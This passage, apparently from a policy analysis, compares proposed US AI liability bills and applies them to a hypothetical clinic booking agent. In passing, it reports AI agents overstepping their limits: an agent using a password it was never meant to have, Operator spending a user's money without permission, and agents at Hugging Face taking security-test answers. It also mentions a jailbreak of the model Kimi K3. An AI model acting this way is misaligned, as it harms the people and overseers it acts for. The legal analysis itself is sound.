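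The developer test would be a significant change. Since 2001 the hacking law has barred civil claims for negligent design of software, and a duty to build in reasonable safeguards is very close to a duty to design carefully. The criminal penalties could also influence sellers with too few assets to fear damages. Murphy has said executives might go to jail.

If the clinics ran the software, the clinic group would be the operator. In an outcome sale the seller runs it, so the seller would take on the operator's liability and may be the developer too. The bill concerns hacking, so it doesn't cover harms A or C. It probably wouldn't cover harm B either if the clinic group had given the agent permission to delete records. It might cover harm B if the agent found a password it was never meant to have, much as the PocketOS agent did.

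Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would cover a wider range of harms. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. For harm A, this would mostly repeat the seller's existing duty under negligence law, though it could extend that duty to the clinic group in states where the contractor rule now protects it. The firm also notes that the draft would override some state AI rules while letting states pass more protective ones, so companies might not get the single national standard the draft promises.

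### The agent's provider as a fiduciary

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants to impose duties on AI agents that shop, book and manage accounts for consumers, similar to those of a fiduciary, who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. "AI agents must be accountable to the people they serve," Warner said, as quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

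Warner's AI AGENT Act would let users send registered agents to large online platforms on the same terms as the users themselves. A summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) lists a duty of loyalty to the user and strict limits on making money from the user's data. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists duties to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, keep auditable records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Contracts could not waive these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce them, with penalties that could be multiplied by the number of users affected.

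The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The law firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator has reportedly already spent someone's money without permission, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). Under Warner's bill the FTC could penalise the provider, but the user might still not get the money back.

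The booking agent in the clinic example works for the clinic group, so its provider would owe the patients no loyalty under this bill. That would change if a patient used their own agent to book. If the clinics' software told that agent that insurance covered the procedure, an ordinarily prudent person in the agent's place might have checked with the insurer. The patient's complaint would then be against their own agent's provider as well as the clinics.

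### The professional who uses AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would protect developers instead. Her RISE Act would give them immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products, on the theory that the professional can judge the output and answers for it. The developer must first publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails, PYMNTS reports. The immunity doesn't cover reckless or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News.

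Suppose a clinic nurse used the software to draft fasting instructions and sent a patient incorrect ones. The developer would be immune, so the patient would have to claim against the nurse and the clinic group. That is reasonable if the nurse could have caught the error, but the clinic group would also pay for flaws that no nurse could detect.

The immunity probably wouldn't apply to an outcome sale, because no licensed professional uses the software. The bill would therefore favour tool sales. In Bek's terms, a developer could be immune if its model powers a lawyer's copilot, but not if it powers an autopilot that sells finished contracts to companies without lawyers. None of the other proposals gives developers such a direct reason to keep a person involved in the work.

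Pearson (2026), a comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes the opposite, shielding end users of AI from negligence claims. Pearson argues that AI models are too complicated and unpredictable for users to bear the risk. That argument suits a small company that buys contracts it can't understand, but it suits the clinic group badly because its nurses know the right fasting times. A shield would remove one of the group's main reasons to have them check.

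### The case for strict liability

Deven Desai's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) favours strict liability as fairer, because it would move risk from the public to the companies that expect large revenues from AI. The Future of Life Institute also supports it, arguing that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when outsiders can't see a developer's decisions about design, training and safety.

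There is also an economic argument for strict liability, because under negligence law careful companies don't pay for the harm they still cause. Suppose the booking company takes every reasonable precaution, and a 1% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 injury remains. Under negligence it owes nothing for that risk, so its price leaves out $10,000 a year of expected harm. Under strict liability it would have to charge about 20 cents more per booking to cover that harm, and the clinic group would then decide whether the service was still worth buying. If it wasn't, the seller would do less of the risky activity. Negligence law wouldn't cause that reduction, because the company already takes reasonable care.

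American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the usual test, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. OpenAI didn't realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterwards, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites.

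That argument is persuasive for testing agents that can hack, but less so for taking bookings, because telling patients when to fast is an everyday activity with a small risk. Even for advanced AI, a court might hesitate because the damage at Hugging Face was digital and the traditional test concerns physical harm. A statute could avoid both problems by defining the danger, as the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill does. Strict liability for the booking agent would have to rest on product law or on a bill like Trahan's.

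### Objections and replies

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) objects that strict liability might not work, could hold back open models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

It might not work because it removes only one of the patient's problems. The patient must still show that the agent caused the injury, and a company that can't pay for the harm it causes has little reason to prevent it. To address the problem of money, a 2024 paper by Weil proposed compulsory insurance, together with punitive damages when a company causes a small harm while risking a much larger one it could never pay for. The Hugging Face agents reportedly took only the answers to a security test, so a court following Weil could have added damages for what they might have taken. That would depart sharply from present law, which generally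 reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Compulsory insurance would matter much more to the clinic's patient than punitive damages.

Open models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run or modify them. A developer that can't monitor or recall its model, and collects no fee from the companies that use it, has no obvious way to pay for their accidents. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. 葉 also reports that a British security company got an open Chinese model, Kimi K3, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

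The Future of Life Institute responds by narrowing the rule. Its catastrophe bill holds a developer that releases a model's weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and exempts universities and makers of software tools. This protects small projects, but not a large company that gives a powerful model away. For ordinary harms, the AI LEAD Act spares a developer from strict liability when someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause. That wouldn't help the developer of an open model that a booking company used unmodified.

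The objection about customers' businesses matters most for outcome sales because, if it is right, developer liability would lead to more of them. Suppose the booking company pays the model developer $5,000 a year out of the $100,000 it receives from the clinic group, and the expected harm from wrong instructions is $10,000 a year. If the law made the developer pay for all of that harm, the developer would lose money on every such customer. It could triple its fee to $15,000, or it could take over the booking business, set its own safeguards, and pay the $10,000 out of $100,000 in revenue.

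A patient might be better off if strict liability led one company to hold the model, the software and the records, because that company could no longer blame a supplier or a customer for the error. It would also probably have far more than $100,000. Competition would suffer, since small sellers would disappear and the clinic group would have fewer companies to switch to after a bad year. OpenAI has begun charging some large customers by the outcome without any such law, so strict liability would speed up a change that has other causes.

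Legislators could weaken the incentive by making the company that runs the agent strictly liable, and the model developer liable only for defects in the model. The developer would then not be liable for harm caused by a customer's badly designed booking software. But the patient would again depend on a seller that might be unable to pay, unless the law also required insurance. The new European product directive comes close to this division of liability, since it also makes a component's maker liable when the component is defective.

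A receptionist who types the wrong time has usually been careless, and the clinic group is already liable for that carelessness. This weakens the objection that strict liability would punish software that is safer than the people it replaces. If the receptionists made the mistake twice as often as the agent, their errors would cost $20,000 a year and the agent's $10,000, so the agent would be cheaper even under strict liability.

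Most of the Republicans at the September hearing worried more broadly that regulation would let China get ahead in AI. That worry would have some basis if a rule applied only to American companies. The AI LEAD Act tries to avoid this problem by requiring foreign developers, before they offer a system in the United States, to appoint a representative there who can receive lawsuits. Collecting a judgment from a company with no American assets would still be difficult, and in that case the bill's special rule would leave the deployer to pay.

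### The proposals applied to the clinic example

The table assumes that Congress enacts each proposal on its own and that the seller, not the clinics' staff, runs the booking agent.

| Proposal | Harm A: injury after wrong instructions | Harm B: deleted booking database | Harm C: wrong advice about insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, as the White House prefers | Patient must usually prove carelessness | Clinic group's contract claim, up to the cap | Patients must usually prove a careless statement, and few would sue over $300 |
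| AI LEAD Act | Seller liable, perhaps strictly; clinic group may have to pay if the seller is insolvent | Clinic group probably can't sue under the Act, but may escape an unreasonable cap | Covered; patients can sue together and recover lawyers' fees |
| CLAIM Act draft | Agent's developer liable without proof of carelessness | Doubtful, because the clinic group is a customer and not a third party | Covered if lost money counts as harm |
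| Future of Life Institute, catastrophe bill | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability bill | Model developer liable if a defect in a frontier model caused the error; seller may share liability | Probably outside, as in ordinary product law | Probably outside, as in ordinary product law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Outside | Covered only if the agent's conduct amounts to hacking | Outside |
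| AI AGENT Act | Outside, unless the patient's own agent was at fault | Outside | Outside, unless the patient's own agent was at fault |
| RISE Act | Little change, because no licensed professional uses the software | No change | No change |
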